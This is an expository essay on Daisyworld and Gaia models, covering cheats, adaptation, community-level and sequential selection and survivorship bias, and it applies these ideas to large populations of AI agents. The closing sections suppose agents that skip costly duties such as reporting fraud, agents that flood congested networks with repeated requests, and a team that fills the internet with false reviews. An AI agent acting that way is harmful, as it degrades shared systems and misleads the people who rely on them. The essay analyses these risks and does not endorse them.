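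The grey daisies do well in mild conditions and badly in extreme ones. Under a bright star, a grey patch overheats, and a daisy benefits more from the coolness of a white patch than from the energy saved on pigment. Lenton and Lovelock conclude that regulation can emerge only from traits that help the individuals carrying them more than they hinder them.

The cheats still weaken regulation somewhat. In the model's equations, this weakening starts when the growth penalty for making pigment is zero. Black and white daisies that coexist are each 5 degrees from their best temperature, while bare ground is almost exactly at it, so a grey seedling there outgrows both and spreads even if it gains no growth bonus from lacking pigment. Lansing and colleagues reported in 1998 that grey daisies without any growth bonus behaved in much the same way as Lovelock's.

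Once only grey daisies remain, the planet reflects as much light as a lifeless one and warms just as fast, so R is 1. White daisies return when the planet is warm enough for their cooler patches to outweigh the bonus. A white patch is about 5 degrees cooler than a grey one. If s is the grey daisies' growth advantage, and u is the number of degrees by which they exceed 22.5°C when the white daisies return, then

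(1 + s)(1 − u²/17.5²) = 1 − (u − 5)²/17.5²

With no advantage u is 2.5, and with an advantage of 5 per cent it is about 4. Black daisies return at a similar distance below 22.5°C. Between these two points nothing regulates the planet:

| Growth advantage of grey daisies | Temperatures without regulation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 to 25°C |
| 5% | 18.5 to 26.5°C |
| 20% | 15 to 30°C |
| 50% | 11 to 34°C |

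A larger growth penalty for pigment therefore widens the unregulated zone at middle temperatures, where daisies can live comfortably without regulation. Regulation returns outside that zone because the bonus for going without pigment multiplies a growth rate that falls to zero at 5°C and 40°C.

### A cheat inside the white stand

Lovelock's grey daisies have to live at the temperature their own colour produces. A cheat that could live at the temperature of a white patch would be far more dangerous.

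Suppose that some unpigmented daisies, the cheats, are mixed so closely with the white ones that they all share one temperature, and that the cheats grow 5 per cent faster. The luminosity is 1.3, at which a bare planet would be too hot for daisies.

In a steady stand, growth only replaces deaths, so white daisies grow at a rate of 0.3. The cheats grow 5 per cent faster, a difference of 0.015. If p is the cheats' share of the stand, the ratio p/(1 − p) grows in proportion to e^(0.015t). Starting from 1 per cent, the cheats reach 4 per cent after 100 units of time, 17 per cent after 200 and 43 per cent after about 290. An average daisy lives for 1/0.3, or 3.3 units, so reaching 43 per cent takes nearly 90 lifetimes.

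The stand of daisies darkens as the cheats' share, p, grows, because its albedo is 0.75 − 0.25p. It warms from 17.5°C to about 33°C as p approaches 43 per cent. Beyond that share, the equations have no solution with living daisies. The planet heats up to 47°C and all the daisies, including the cheats, die.

No cheat would have done better by making pigment, because it would have borne the whole burden of making it while sharing the cooling with the entire stand. If cheats saved 1 per cent, the same collapse would take about five times as long. Whether cheats destroy regulation therefore depends less on how much they save than on whether they can share the private benefit of those who contribute to it.

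### Daisies that adapt to the heat

Cheats prefer the same temperature as the other daisies. In 1991 Ralph Keeling added a plant with a different preference, which he called kudzu. It was as dark as the black daisies but grew best at 33°C, and it outgrew them on warm, dark ground until they died out. Black daisies in the original model are already too warm, so they decline when the planet warms. Kudzu is still too cool at that point, so warming helps it spread, which warms the planet further. The white daisies died out at a lower luminosity than usual, and eventually everything else died too.

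Keeling chose the kudzu's properties by hand, but in "Darwinian Daisyworld" (1998), Robertson and Robinson let ordinary daisies evolve in the same direction. They made each type's optimum move slowly towards the temperature around it, because black daisies are always slightly too warm and any offspring that prefer warmer ground should spread. As the star brightened, the black daisies shifted their optimum upwards instead of giving way to white ones. Even slow adaptation weakened the regulation, and fast adaptation destroyed it.

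The set point disappears in this model because the daisies soon come to prefer any temperature that lasts. They may still thrive without it. In *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, Williams (2006) let preferred temperatures vary freely in a simpler Daisyworld and found that the temperature followed the star's brightness while the daisy population flourished. Counting only the daisies would not have revealed the loss of regulation.

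### Limits on adaptation

Lenton and Lovelock objected that these daisies could adapt to anything, including temperatures near absolute zero. Real organisms can't, because chemistry limits how fast they can grow in extreme heat or cold. They added such a limit by giving the growth rate a second factor:

β(T) = [1 − k(T − Topt)²] × [1 − k′(Topt − Tideal)²]

Topt is the temperature a daisy currently prefers, and Tideal is the temperature at which the chemistry of life works best. The constants k and k′ set how steeply growth falls with distance from each. A daisy can still adapt to hotter ground, but doing so lowers its maximum growth rate, and at some point cooling its patch helps it grow more than adapting further would.

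With limited adaptation, regulation returned but was weak, although the daisies survived over a much wider range of luminosity, from 0.51 to 2.32. Lenton and Lovelock measured regulation by varying the star's brightness slightly and comparing the resulting temperature changes on living and lifeless planets. Their measure, damping, converts to the ratio used here by R = 1/(1 − damping). Average damping was −3.94 in the original model (R ≈ 0.2) and −0.43 with limited adaptation (R ≈ 0.7). The adapting daisies therefore removed about 30 per cent of a small disturbance, compared with about 80 per cent for the original ones. They survived over a wider range mainly because they could tolerate more extreme temperatures.

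Robertson and Robinson let preferred temperature evolve but not colour, and described only changes in preferred temperature as Darwinian. Wood and colleagues call this arbitrary, and their criticism is fair because natural selection can act on both traits.

Selection on colour can even create regulation. Lenton and Lovelock started one model with only grey daisies and let their albedo mutate in steps of 0.05. Paler types appeared and took over as the star brightened. When the daisies could become perfect reflectors, they survived up to a luminosity of 3.2, at which a lifeless planet would be at 130°C. Their survival depended on useful mutations arriving in time. At a low mutation rate, only one run in ten produced every paler type; in two runs, no new type became common and the original daisies died out at a luminosity of about 1.1.

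When daisies' colour and preferred temperature can both evolve, the trait that evolves faster tends to decide the outcome. Williams made colour mutate with a probability of 0.2 at each reproduction and preferred temperature with a probability of 0.002. The planet then held one temperature for a long time, until the daisies could not get any paler. That community collapsed, and another replaced it and regulated around a higher temperature. When the two traits changed equally fast, regulation disappeared.

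Wood and colleagues describe a further outcome from their 2006 model, in which daisies spread across a grid. Dark daisies that preferred heat prospered while the planet was crowded because they took space from others, even though they made the climate worse for everyone. The population then crashed. Areas that happened to be free of these cheats recovered first and restored regulation, until new cheats appeared. The cycle lasted hundreds of daisy generations, and life survived it.

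### What Daisyworld cannot do without

Williams simplified the model to find out which of its assumptions matter. In his version the planet is a grid of 100 patches, each bare or occupied by one type of daisy. Neighbours compete to colonise bare patches, and the faster-growing type is more likely to win. As in Harvey's version, a simpler growth curve and simpler physics left the regulation intact.

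To test whether daisies need a local benefit, he set every patch to the planet's average temperature at each step. Significant regulation disappeared, as in the original model with perfect heat flow. A little regulation remained because a population that happened to push the temperature in the right direction could grow, but nothing stopped its mix of colours from drifting.

In another test, Williams let daisies colonise bare patches at random, whatever the patch's temperature. This represents a world where selection acts on something unrelated to climate, such as leaf size. Colour drifted and regulation disappeared again. The test does not cover the worse case, in which a trait that helps its owner harms regulation, as kudzu's preference for heat does.

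Williams concludes that Daisyworld needs a growth rate that peaks at some fixed temperature, surroundings that a daisy can improve for itself, and limits on adaptation. He sums up the last two as ability and need, meaning that daisies must be able to change their surroundings and must benefit from doing so. He considers the local benefit the most contentious requirement, because marine microbes seem to regulate ocean chemistry even though water quickly carries away what they release. That led him to a second model, based on competition between whole communities.

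### Regulation with no local benefit

McDonald-Gibson, Dyke and colleagues (2008), in *Environmental regulation can arise under minimal assumptions*, found regulation in a population where every organism experiences the same conditions. Dyke analyses a simplified version, which can be pictured as 2,000 microbes in a well-stirred flask. Each microbe has one gene that sets its optimum level of some chemical, from 15 to 85, and another that makes it raise or lower the level in the flask by 0.05. It tolerates levels within 5 units of its optimum. Both genes mutate. At each step some pairs of microbes compete, and a copy of the fitter one replaces the other.

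An outside force slowly pushes the chemical level up. When Dyke switched off the microbes' effects, their preferences followed the level upwards, as in Darwinian Daisyworld. With the effects switched on, the level stopped at about 15 and stayed there until the outside force reached about 110.

The mechanism is the same as in the Daisystat, and Dyke illustrates it with a small example. In it, microbes that prefer levels of 15, 20 and 25 all raise the level, while those that prefer 30 lower it. When the level reaches 15, the first group multiplies and pushes the level past the group's optimum, towards 20. The groups that prefer 20 and 25 then do the same in turn. When the level gets close enough to 30, the last group multiplies and pushes it back down, and it settles between 25 and 30.

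If each group is equally likely to raise or lower the level, the chance that five groups in a row raise it is 1 in 32, so the runaway soon ends. This is Dyke's answer to James Kirchner, an earth scientist who argued that a planet where positive and negative feedback are equally likely would need luck to stay stable. Dyke writes that this regulation arises "not in spite of, but because of natural selection". Selection acts on the microbes' preferences, and their effects on the flask accompany those preferences.

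The result is compatible with Williams's finding that regulation failed once all daisies shared one temperature. His daisies in that test also shared one optimum, so a change in temperature could not favour one colour over another, whereas Dyke's microbes have different optima. Regulation needs types that respond differently to the same disturbance, either because their surroundings differ, as in Daisyworld, or because their preferences do.

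*Multiple states of environmental regulation in well-mixed model biospheres* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) describes another mechanism, in which changes in population size regulate the temperature. The model's microbes change the temperature as a by-product of feeding. If a mutation doubled the warming from each microbe, for example, the population would halve and the total warming would stay the same. But a mutation that turned warming into cooling could cause an abrupt jump to a different temperature.

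This kind of control works on only one side of the optimum, as it did for the black daisies under white clouds. On the model planets of *A Biotic Habitable Zone* (2023), microbes cool the planet by consuming heat-trapping gases, and they regulate its temperature only when the planet is colder than they prefer.

In *Notes from the Greenhouse World* (2009), species' preferred temperatures evolve while their metabolism changes the atmosphere. In some simulations this ended in a tragedy of the commons, in which organisms ruined the conditions they all depended on. The paper still concludes that the danger is much smaller than critics of Gaia imply.

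### Diversity and its limits

The regulation Dyke describes does not last at any particular level. Nothing selects for an organism's effect on the flask, so mutation gradually mixes organisms that raise the level with those that lower it. Once both sides contain the same mixture, a shift between them no longer corrects anything. Organisms with intermediate preferences also have an advantage, which draws the two sides together. A mutant may also appear that both prefers a higher level and raises it, and its spread can break the balance altogether.

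More mutation therefore shortens each stable period, but it also supplies the variety needed to start another. In Dyke's simulations, the total time under regulation rose with the mutation rate up to 0.3, then fell sharply. Without mutation, the population soon contained only two preferences, and after the first stable period ended it had almost no chance of entering another. Even with the outside force held constant for five million steps, the level jumped repeatedly from one value to another.

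Dyke takes this as evidence that more complex ecosystems can be more stable, because they recover better from disturbance even though they resist it less. He qualifies the comparison because real ecosystems gain diversity by migration as well as mutation. Dyke and Weaver (2013), in *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems*, likewise found that stability typically increased with biological diversity and then levelled off. Robert May's earlier theoretical work, published in 1972, found that more species and stronger connections make an ecosystem less stable. His model had linear interactions between species and no shared environment for them to alter.

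Regulation depends on time as well as variety. When the outside force rose over 100,000 steps, a population of 10,000 microbes regulated the level for 84 per cent of the test. When it rose over 10,000 steps, the same population did not regulate the level at all, because replacing enough microbes took too long.

These models also leave out the growth penalty that made cheats a problem. Dyke's microbes raise or lower the level without growing any more slowly, and those of Nicholson and colleagues change it just by feeding. If changing the level slowed growth, microbes that didn't change it would outgrow the others under the same conditions, like the cheats inside the white stand. The well-mixed models show that regulation can arise without a private benefit to the microbes responsible, provided that it doesn't slow their growth.

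### What each route would require of AI agents

Cheats can remove regulation among AI agents only if the regulating behaviour takes time or resources, others share its benefits, and people copy the agents that skip it. A trading agent that checks its own partners for fraud protects itself, much as a white daisy cools its own patch, and a cheat that doesn't check will do badly when fraud is common. Reporting fraudsters is more vulnerable to cheats, because it takes extra time and protects every other trader, including those that never report anyone.

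Fast copying would leave less time to notice the problem. In the white stand example, a saving of 5 per cent caused the collapse after nearly 90 lifetimes. A similar process would take most of a century if operators replaced their agents once a year, but about three months if they replaced them every day.

Shifting tolerances would matter if retraining agents to cope with bad conditions were cheaper than improving the conditions. Developers whose agents kept running into false information online could teach them to work around it, and the agents would then have less reason to correct it or avoid producing it. Williams's results suggest comparing how fast agents change their surroundings with how fast developers change what the agents can tolerate. Regulation has a chance if the first is much faster, or if there is some limit that retraining can't change, such as a need for electricity or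 paying customers.

The kudzu route requires agents that do better than their rivals in damaged conditions and add to the damage. On an overloaded network, for instance, an agent that sends every request ten times may get through when agents that send fewer do not, and its advantage grows as its extra requests worsen the congestion.

The well-mixed models' solution applies to AI systems only if the agents' useful effects are by-products of work they already do and the agents differ in the conditions that suit them. Agents built on the same language model might share tolerances. They would then all respond to a disturbance in the same way, as Williams's daisies did when they all had the same temperature and the same optimum.

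## Whether selection can act on a whole system

Evolution can destroy regulation in Daisyworld, and nothing in the model reliably restores it. Animals face a similar threat from their own cells, since a cell that divides without restraint may do well for a while. But animals whose cells do this leave fewer offspring, so natural selection among animals has favoured defences against it. A biosphere, or a worldwide population of AI agents, would have comparable protection only if selection could also act on the whole system.

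### The objection of Doolittle and Dawkins

Ford Doolittle argued in 1981 that it could not, in a review of Lovelock's first book on Gaia. Doolittle later recalled that the book "both delighted and infuriated" him. He accepted that life had profoundly changed the Earth, but not that it had done so in a way adapted to keep itself going. In a passage that Boyle quotes, he reasoned that if natural selection had produced Gaia, organisms that helped to maintain her would have to leave more offspring than organisms that did not. In 1982 Richard Dawkins added that selection could not have worked on the planet as a whole either. Together, their argument runs as follows:

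1. A complex arrangement that benefits the thing it belongs to needs an explanation, and natural selection is the only one available.
2. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, survive and reproduce at different rates because of it, and pass the differences on to their offspring.
3. There is only one biosphere, so it does not belong to a population.
4. The biosphere has no offspring, so it cannot pass anything on.
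5. Selection among organisms favours whatever helps those organisms, regardless of its effect on the planet.

If living things do regulate the climate for their common good, it follows that they do so by luck.

The second premise is a set of conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Applied literally to Gaia, they require a whole population of biospheres, some of which fail. According to *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (2025), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, critiques that imagined such a population bordered on parody.

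James Kirchner reinforced the fifth premise. As Williams summarises his argument, a trait's effect on the global environment reaches organisms with and without the trait, so the effect gives neither group an advantage. Traits that stabilise the climate are therefore no more likely to spread than traits that destabilise it. Kirchner also argued that organisms adapt to whatever conditions they find, so a planet would look well suited to its inhabitants even if nothing regulated it.

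Daisyworld avoids the fifth premise by giving each daisy a private share of its effect on the climate, but it does not avoid the others. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, point out that regulation in such models is a side effect of selection on individuals. An earthworm, for example, burrows for its own benefit, and the looser soil happens to support more kinds of plants. Such a by-product can be reliable for a long time, but if worms evolved to burrow less, no selection for plant variety would reverse the change.

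Hermida and Okasha think that a by-product can later acquire a function. For example, animals of some species might travel far from their birthplace to avoid inbreeding, which gives those species a wider range. If wide-ranging species go extinct less often, selection among species favours a wide range, and the by-product acquires a function at the species level. The dispute over Gaia is therefore about whether any selection takes place at the level of the whole system, and each of Gaia's defenders proposes a different candidate for that selection.

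### Selection among communities

Selection needs a population, and there is only one biosphere. In Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton's Flask model, the population is the many local communities within the biosphere, which can compete with one another.

Williams modelled an array of connected flasks, each with a steady inflow of chemicals and its own microbes. A microbe's genes determine which nutrients it eats and what it excretes. It divides when it grows large enough and dies if it shrinks too far. As it feeds, it also changes the levels of chemicals that it does not eat but that affect how well every microbe in the flask grows. Because the liquid in each flask is well mixed, a microbe that improves it helps its neighbours as much as itself, so selection within the flask neither favours nor opposes the improvement.

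In models of microbes living in connected flasks, selection can act on whole communities because some liquid passes between the flasks. A community that improves its own liquid becomes denser, so more of its microbes reach neighbouring flasks, where they displace sparser communities that spoil their surroundings. According to *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025), regulation tends to emerge and persist in this way whether the microbes share one fixed environmental preference or can adapt their preferences. After an abrupt disturbance to the environment, the average effect of the microbes tended to oppose the disturbance. This selection works when environmental conditions limit growth more than the supply of nutrients does, because otherwise a community gains little by improving its surroundings.

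William Swenson and colleagues showed in 2000 that real communities can respond to selection. They grew microbes in test tubes, measured the pH of each tube, and seeded the next generation from the tube with the highest pH or, in a second series, the lowest. Williams reports that the pH moved further from its starting level with every generation. This shows that communities can pass on their traits, but because the experimenters chose which communities to propagate, it does not show that natural selection would favour regulation.

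Inheritance is the weak point of this solution. *Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025) cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's rule that something with too many parents has no parents at all. A community seeded from one other community resembles it, but one assembled from fifty sources resembles none of them in particular, so the success of any one source is not passed on. The flasks therefore need enough mixing for good communities to spread, but not so much that all the communities blend together.

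The mechanism also applies only to conditions that differ from place to place. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a community that removes some of it shares the benefit with every other community on Earth.

### Collapse and restart

Sequential selection replaces many simultaneous trials with a series of trials on one system. Richard Betts and Lenton proposed it as an explanation for the Earth's long habitability. If a new form of life destabilises the climate, conditions worsen until it dies out, often along with much else, whereas life that steadies the climate lasts. The planet therefore spends much longer in stable arrangements than in unstable ones, even though it doesn't compete with other planets or reproduce.

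Lee Worden's *Notes from the Greenhouse World* demonstrates this in a family of models. Each species feeds on one atmospheric gas and turns it into another, and the mixture of gases sets the temperature on a scale from 0 to 100. A species can survive only within 10 degrees of its preferred temperature, which evolves. Worden did not specify a desirable climate.

In the simplest case, a single species produces a greenhouse gas on a planet whose temperature would otherwise be 0. The species initially prefers 20 and warms the planet to almost 30, the most it can tolerate, where its growth slows and prevents further warming. Mutants that prefer warmer conditions then take over. As they do, the planet's temperature rises by less than the species' preferred temperature, until the two meet at about 48, a value nobody chose.

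Larger communities of random species usually lost some members before they settled into a stable arrangement. Worden then added another random species, which sometimes upset the arrangement. One planet regained stability 17 times, passing through more than 25 arrangements, before everything on it died. In the final collapse, a newcomer displaced two species and the planet cooled slightly. The cold harmed the remaining species, and their decline cooled the planet further.

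Such collapses tended to come after 10 to 30 changes in the community. If each change had had an even chance of destroying the community, fewer than one run in a thousand would have survived ten changes. Worden concludes that the communities tended to survive more than luck alone would explain. This is reasonable, although a community could beat even odds and still regulate itself poorly. In some communities only two species determined the temperature, which always settled halfway between their preferences, and the others had to adapt or die.

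*Selection Principles for Gaia* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2019) quotes proponents of sequential selection as acknowledging that it "cannot refine regulatory mechanisms over time". Natural selection can improve an eye because each generation inherits the previous version, but a planet that starts afresh after every collapse has no previous version to improve.

### Survival without reproduction

In 2014 Doolittle himself defended a form of selection that could apply to Gaia. He argued that natural selection needs differences in survival, but not reproduction. If the individuals in a population never bred or aged, accidents would still kill some of them, while chance mutations would make others harder to kill. Eventually most of the survivors would carry protective mutations. Hermida and Okasha accept that this counts as natural selection, although they note that Godfrey-Smith calls selection without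 reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process".

The example still has a population, however, and Hermida and Okasha argue that the reasoning fails when there is only one individual. Lucky changes may have kept it alive, but there was no group in which individuals with those changes outlasted those without them. Darwin's theory explains how a population changes as some members leave more descendants or last longer than others, so a single thing that changes over time needs a different kind of explanation.

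Doolittle replies that there was a population at the beginning. All known life descends from the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. LUCA had competitors, whose descendants all died out. Doolittle treats LUCA's whole family tree as what selection favoured, and the tree's resemblance to its earlier self as a form of inheritance. He thinks the tree lasted because of properties that no single cell has, such as the variety of its species and their ability to exchange genes. He compares it to bacteria in a vessel that keeps them at a constant density. A strain whose members vary in their preferred temperature does worse than uniform strains while the temperature is steady, but outlasts them when it fluctuates.

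This answers the objection about population better than the one about regulation. The properties Doolittle lists would help life withstand a changing climate but would not obviously keep it steady. Rival lineages on the same planet would also have shared the benefits of any global regulation, so regulation could hardly have determined which of them survived.

### What memory adds

In *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, Arthur and Nicholson (2024) reduce these processes to dice games. The number on a die is how many turns it stays unchanged, and represents the length of a stable period.

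In a dice model of selection by survival, a player rolls many ten-sided dice once and removes each die after the number of rounds it shows. The average of the remaining dice climbs from 5.5 to 10, although no die has changed. In the model of sequential selection, the player has one die and rolls it again each time the number of rounds it shows has passed. An observer who looks at random moments will see an average of 7, because high numbers stay on the table longer, but this average does not rise as the game goes on.

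In a third game the die starts with one face and gains another each time it shows its highest number. A die with M faces needs M rolls on average to do this, and each roll lasts about M/2 turns, so the next face takes about M²/2 turns to arrive. Adding these waits together gives about M³/6 turns to reach M faces. The expected number on the die after t turns is

(2∛(6t) + 1)/3

or about 12 after a thousand turns and 121 after a million. The die really does improve, but at a rate that keeps falling, because long stable periods leave fewer occasions for change.

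Arthur and Nicholson had already tested the idea on simulated ecosystems in the Tangled Nature Model, where species have random effects on one another and on how many individuals the environment can support. In a version without mutation, they replaced every ecosystem that died out with a new random one. Restarts became rarer over time only because a restart eventually produced an ecosystem that lasted. When ecosystems began with more species, they tended to end up larger, and stability came sooner.

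With mutation switched on, a few abundant species that benefited one another formed a core, surrounded by a cloud of rare species. From time to time a mutant multiplied while harming the core species, and the core broke up. The fastest-growing combination of the remaining species, including ones that had been rare, became the next core, so the model carried a memory from one core to the next. Each new core tended to support a larger population than the last, which made it harder for new mutants to spread and sustained a larger cloud from which a later core could form.

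Across 1,000 runs of 100,000 generations each, average population and diversity rose with the logarithm of time, and collapses became less frequent. The species' combined effect on their environment was consistently favourable but did not appear to improve. Arthur and Nicholson conclude that the process needs natural selection among the members, periodic collapses and a reservoir of diversity. On Earth, the reservoir might consist of dormant microbes, which can revive after decades or much longer, and places where species survive an ice age.

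*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2023) added a temperature for the species to regulate. Every species did best at 100, the planet would be at 105 without life, and each species had a random warming or cooling effect. About 9 per cent of the runs died out, compared with 3 per cent when the temperature without life was 100. Among the surviving runs, the proportion at or below 100 increased because collapses cooled some overheated planets. Removing failed planets cannot cool the remaining ones, so this is better evidence for memory than a falling number of collapses.

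However, the result depends on a rule that no species could change its preferred temperature. Arthur and Nicholson imposed this rule so that any improvement had to come from life's effect on the planet. In the Daisyworld models, regulation disappeared when preferred temperatures could change freely, and this experiment does not show that memory would prevent that loss.

### Cumulative selection

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, places these processes in a common framework. He argues that a system can adapt without reproducing if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state is about as persistent as the states just before it. A change that makes the system less persistent is soon followed by another change, while one that makes it more persistent lasts longer. Lewontin's recipe is the special case in which the system is a population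 and its features persist through reproduction.

Arthur uses a combination lock that Dawkins devised to show why the third condition, memory, matters. The lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and opens only at one phrase. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase. If each wheel stopped when it reached the right letter, the search would take about a minute and a half. Even if the wheels had to stop in order from left to right, it would take only about ten minutes.

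More attempts do little to make up for a lack of memory. A billion random spins can be expected to find a phrase of about 6 letters, and a billion people making a billion spins each would reach only about 12. Arthur uses this to dismiss the idea that, with so many planets in the galaxy, one was bound to regulate itself by chance. The memory also has to be reliable, because the search becomes random again if wheels that have found the right letter slip too often.

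By these criteria, selection by survival in a fixed population is only a sieve, because it generates nothing new. Sequential selection is cumulative only if something carries over from one collapse to the next. Daisyworld meets all three conditions. On a planet that is too hot, the share of light the surface reflects varies as daisies are born and die, dark states don't last as long as light ones, and the changes are small.

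Arthur concedes that this adds little to the usual analysis of Daisyworld. It also answers a different question from the one Doolittle and Dawkins asked. The process reaches a suitable level of reflected light, but the modellers had already supplied the two colours and the growth curve. A marble in a gently shaken bowl seems to meet the conditions too. Its position varies, it leaves the steep sides sooner than the bottom, and it moves a little at a time, yet nobody would call its resting place an adaptation. Arthur says that meeting the conditions makes cumulative selection a plausible explanation but does not show that it is the right one.

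He also includes the usual method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. That makes a model the product of cumulative selection, but towards a designed goal, because developers decide what counts as an error.

### Which process AI agents could undergo

A company might run hundreds of separate teams of AI agents, copy the teams that work well and delete the rest. Doolittle and Dawkins's objection does not apply to these teams, because they vary, differ in success and reproduce. It does apply to the worldwide population of agents, which has no rivals and does not reproduce. Selection could act on that population only through collapse and restart (sequential selection). *Notes from the Greenhouse World* makes a similar distinction for human communities. Worden recommends thinking in terms of selection among communities that are in contact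 and compete, and he reserves sequential selection for an isolated system.

Selection among teams of AI agents has an advantage over selection among microbial communities, because an operator can copy software exactly. If the copy includes each agent's instructions, records and permissions, the new team has one parent and closely resembles it. A team built from the best agents of fifty others may lose the arrangement that made any of those teams work. A failed team does little harm as long as the damage stays inside it, because the operator can delete it and keep the others.

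The trials have to be frequent, however. If agents within a team copy one another's methods, agents that skip a duty benefiting the whole team can spread like the cheats inside the white stand of daisies. If an operator compared teams too rarely, most teams might already have stopped performing the duty, leaving few good ones to copy.

Success may also have little to do with how well a team regulates itself. In Hermida and Okasha's example, if grey squirrels replace red ones because each grey squirrel is a better forager, selection has acted on individuals, and the fate of the two species is a consequence. A team of agents might likewise succeed because its members run on a better language model. Copying the team would spread the model, along with whatever habits of cooperation the team happened to have. In the Flask model, good order helps a community only when disorder is what limits it.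 If computing capacity is the tighter limit, or if operators copy the teams that earn most, selection will favour computing capacity or earnings instead.

Even if selection among teams worked, it would protect only what each team does not share with others. A team could keep accurate internal records while filling the public internet with false reviews, and the reviews would harm its rivals as much as the team itself. Selection would therefore not act against the team for this damage, just as it does not act against a single microbe that fouls a well-mixed flask.

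The worldwide population allows few trials. Suppose a stable arrangement has ten features, each with ten possible settings, only one of which works. Restarts that chose every setting at random would need ten billion attempts on average. By Arthur's formulas, restarts that kept each correct setting would need between about 30 and 90, depending on whether the settings could be found in any order. Even the lower figure is far too many if every attempt ends in a worldwide collapse. Failures confined to one network or one country would do less harm, but they would reveal little about problems that appear only at full scale.

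Inheritance would have to come from whatever survived the collapse, such as stored models, backups and records. An exact backup is not enough, because it restores the flaws that caused the failure. In the Tangled Nature Model, later cores could draw on rare species that had played little part in the previous core. The equivalent for AI would be older models, rival designs and systems that had been kept apart, but few of these would exist if most agents ran on a handful of similar models. Engineers who studied the collapse could improve the next version much faster than chance would, but the correction would then come from people, as it does in Millidge's argument from repeated trials.

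The system must also be able to recover from the failure. Arthur suggests that another condition could come before his three, that the variations do not kill the system. Arthur and Nicholson restarted ecosystems that died out in the memoryless version of the Tangled Nature Model. Nobody restarted the planet in Greenhouse World that had recovered 17 times, and it stayed dead. People would probably need to restart a collapsed population of AI agents, and they could do so only if they still had working power, communications and computers after the collapse.

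## What surviving systems can and cannot tell us

If a worldwide population of AI agents gets only a few attempts at a stable arrangement, it matters how often a first attempt works. Ecosystems, economies and cities seem to offer encouraging evidence because most of the familiar ones have lasted a long time, even though they contain huge numbers of participants with conflicting aims and nobody runs them as a whole.

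Some complex systems are familiar to us partly because they lasted. A complex system that has existed for a long time has usually reached some kind of equilibrium, with each participant in its own niche. Systems that never reached equilibrium, and participants that never found a niche, are no longer around to study. Judging a whole group by the members that remain is called survivorship bias, and some writers on AI safety forums think it explains why so many people expect a world of many strong AIs to settle into a stable balance.

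Failures are easy to find in ecosystems and economies. Lake Victoria lost hundreds of species of cichlid, a family of freshwater fish, many of them after people introduced the Nile perch. Guam lost most of its forest bird species to an invasive snake. Most startups fail. In these cases the larger system carried on without the participants it lost, and an economy can be healthy even when most new firms fail. With AI, the larger system's survival would be little comfort, because people would be among the participants that could be lost.

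### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose 1,000 new systems start and 5 per cent of them regulate themselves. Ninety per cent of the self-regulating systems survive, compared with 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Started | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate themselves | 50 | 45 |
| Do not | 950 | 9.5 |

About 5 per cent of the systems that started regulated themselves, compared with about 83 per cent of the survivors (45 out of 54.5). The next system has a 5 per cent chance of regulating itself and a 5.5 per cent chance of surviving. Someone who saw only the survivors might wrongly conclude that complex systems usually regulate themselves and expect the next one to do so.

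The general rule is

odds among survivors = odds at the start × (survival rate of regulators / survival rate of the rest)

which here gives (5/95) × (90/1), or about 4.7 to 1. The result depends heavily on how the unregulated systems fare. If 10 per cent of them survived instead of 1 per cent, there would be 95 of them among the survivors, and only 32 per cent of survivors would regulate themselves. A system's age is therefore good evidence of regulation only where unregulated systems rarely last.

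We can't infer from the survivors what share of new systems regulate themselves unless we know the survival rates. Suppose instead that half of 1,000 new systems regulate themselves, and that 90 per cent of those survive, along with 19 per cent of the rest. That leaves 450 self-regulating systems and 95 others, so 83 per cent of the survivors again regulate themselves. But a new system's chance of surviving is now 54.5 per cent, ten times the earlier figure.

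### Earth as a survivor

People can still count a startup after it fails, but if life dies out on a planet, nobody is left there to notice. Observers can arise only where life has lasted long enough to produce them, which took 3 or 4 billion years on Earth. This is an application of the weak anthropic principle, which holds that people can observe only facts consistent with their own existence.

Lenton, Daines and colleagues apply the principle to the Gaia hypothesis in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*. For example, oxygen had to rise to nearly its present level before the atmosphere could support a brain that uses about 20 watts. Complex life probably also needs stabilising feedbacks of a certain number or strength. If so, observers would find such feedbacks on their own planet even if most planets with life lacked them.

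This reasoning depends on there being many planets. If Earth were the only one, its long habitability would be a remarkable coincidence unless living planets usually regulated themselves. But our galaxy alone has billions of small, rocky planets at suitable distances from their stars. If only one in a million stayed habitable long enough for observers to arise, that would still be a thousand in every billion, and any observers on them would look back on a long habitable past, just as they would if regulation were common. Earth's history is therefore weak evidence that living planets usually regulate themselves. Some philosophers would give it more weight, because they think a person's own existence favours theories in which more observers exist.

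*The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) concludes that observers should expect to live on a planet with an unusually long habitable period, and that short periods like the one Mars seems to have had may therefore be much more common than Earth's history suggests.

In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) call the simplest form of selection by survival "little more than the anthropic principle" when applied to Gaia. They still consider it useful as a null model, a baseline that any stronger claim about regulation has to beat. Arthur and Nicholson think anthropic arguments are inadequate for guiding the search for life, and note the common complaint that such arguments predict little.

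Some of them do make predictions, however. *Earth Is Not Random*, a blog post, quotes a study that compared the Earth with simulated populations of similar planets. The study found that the Earth's Milankovitch cycles, slow changes in orbit and tilt that affect climate, were unusually slow on three separate tests. It puts the probability of all three results occurring by chance below 1 in 100,000. It infers that observers may tend to arise on planets whose orbits happen to favour a stable climate, which would undermine the Gaia hypothesis. The finding leaves less of the Earth's stability to be explained by life, but a planet can have both a lucky orbit and feedbacks that stabilise its climate.

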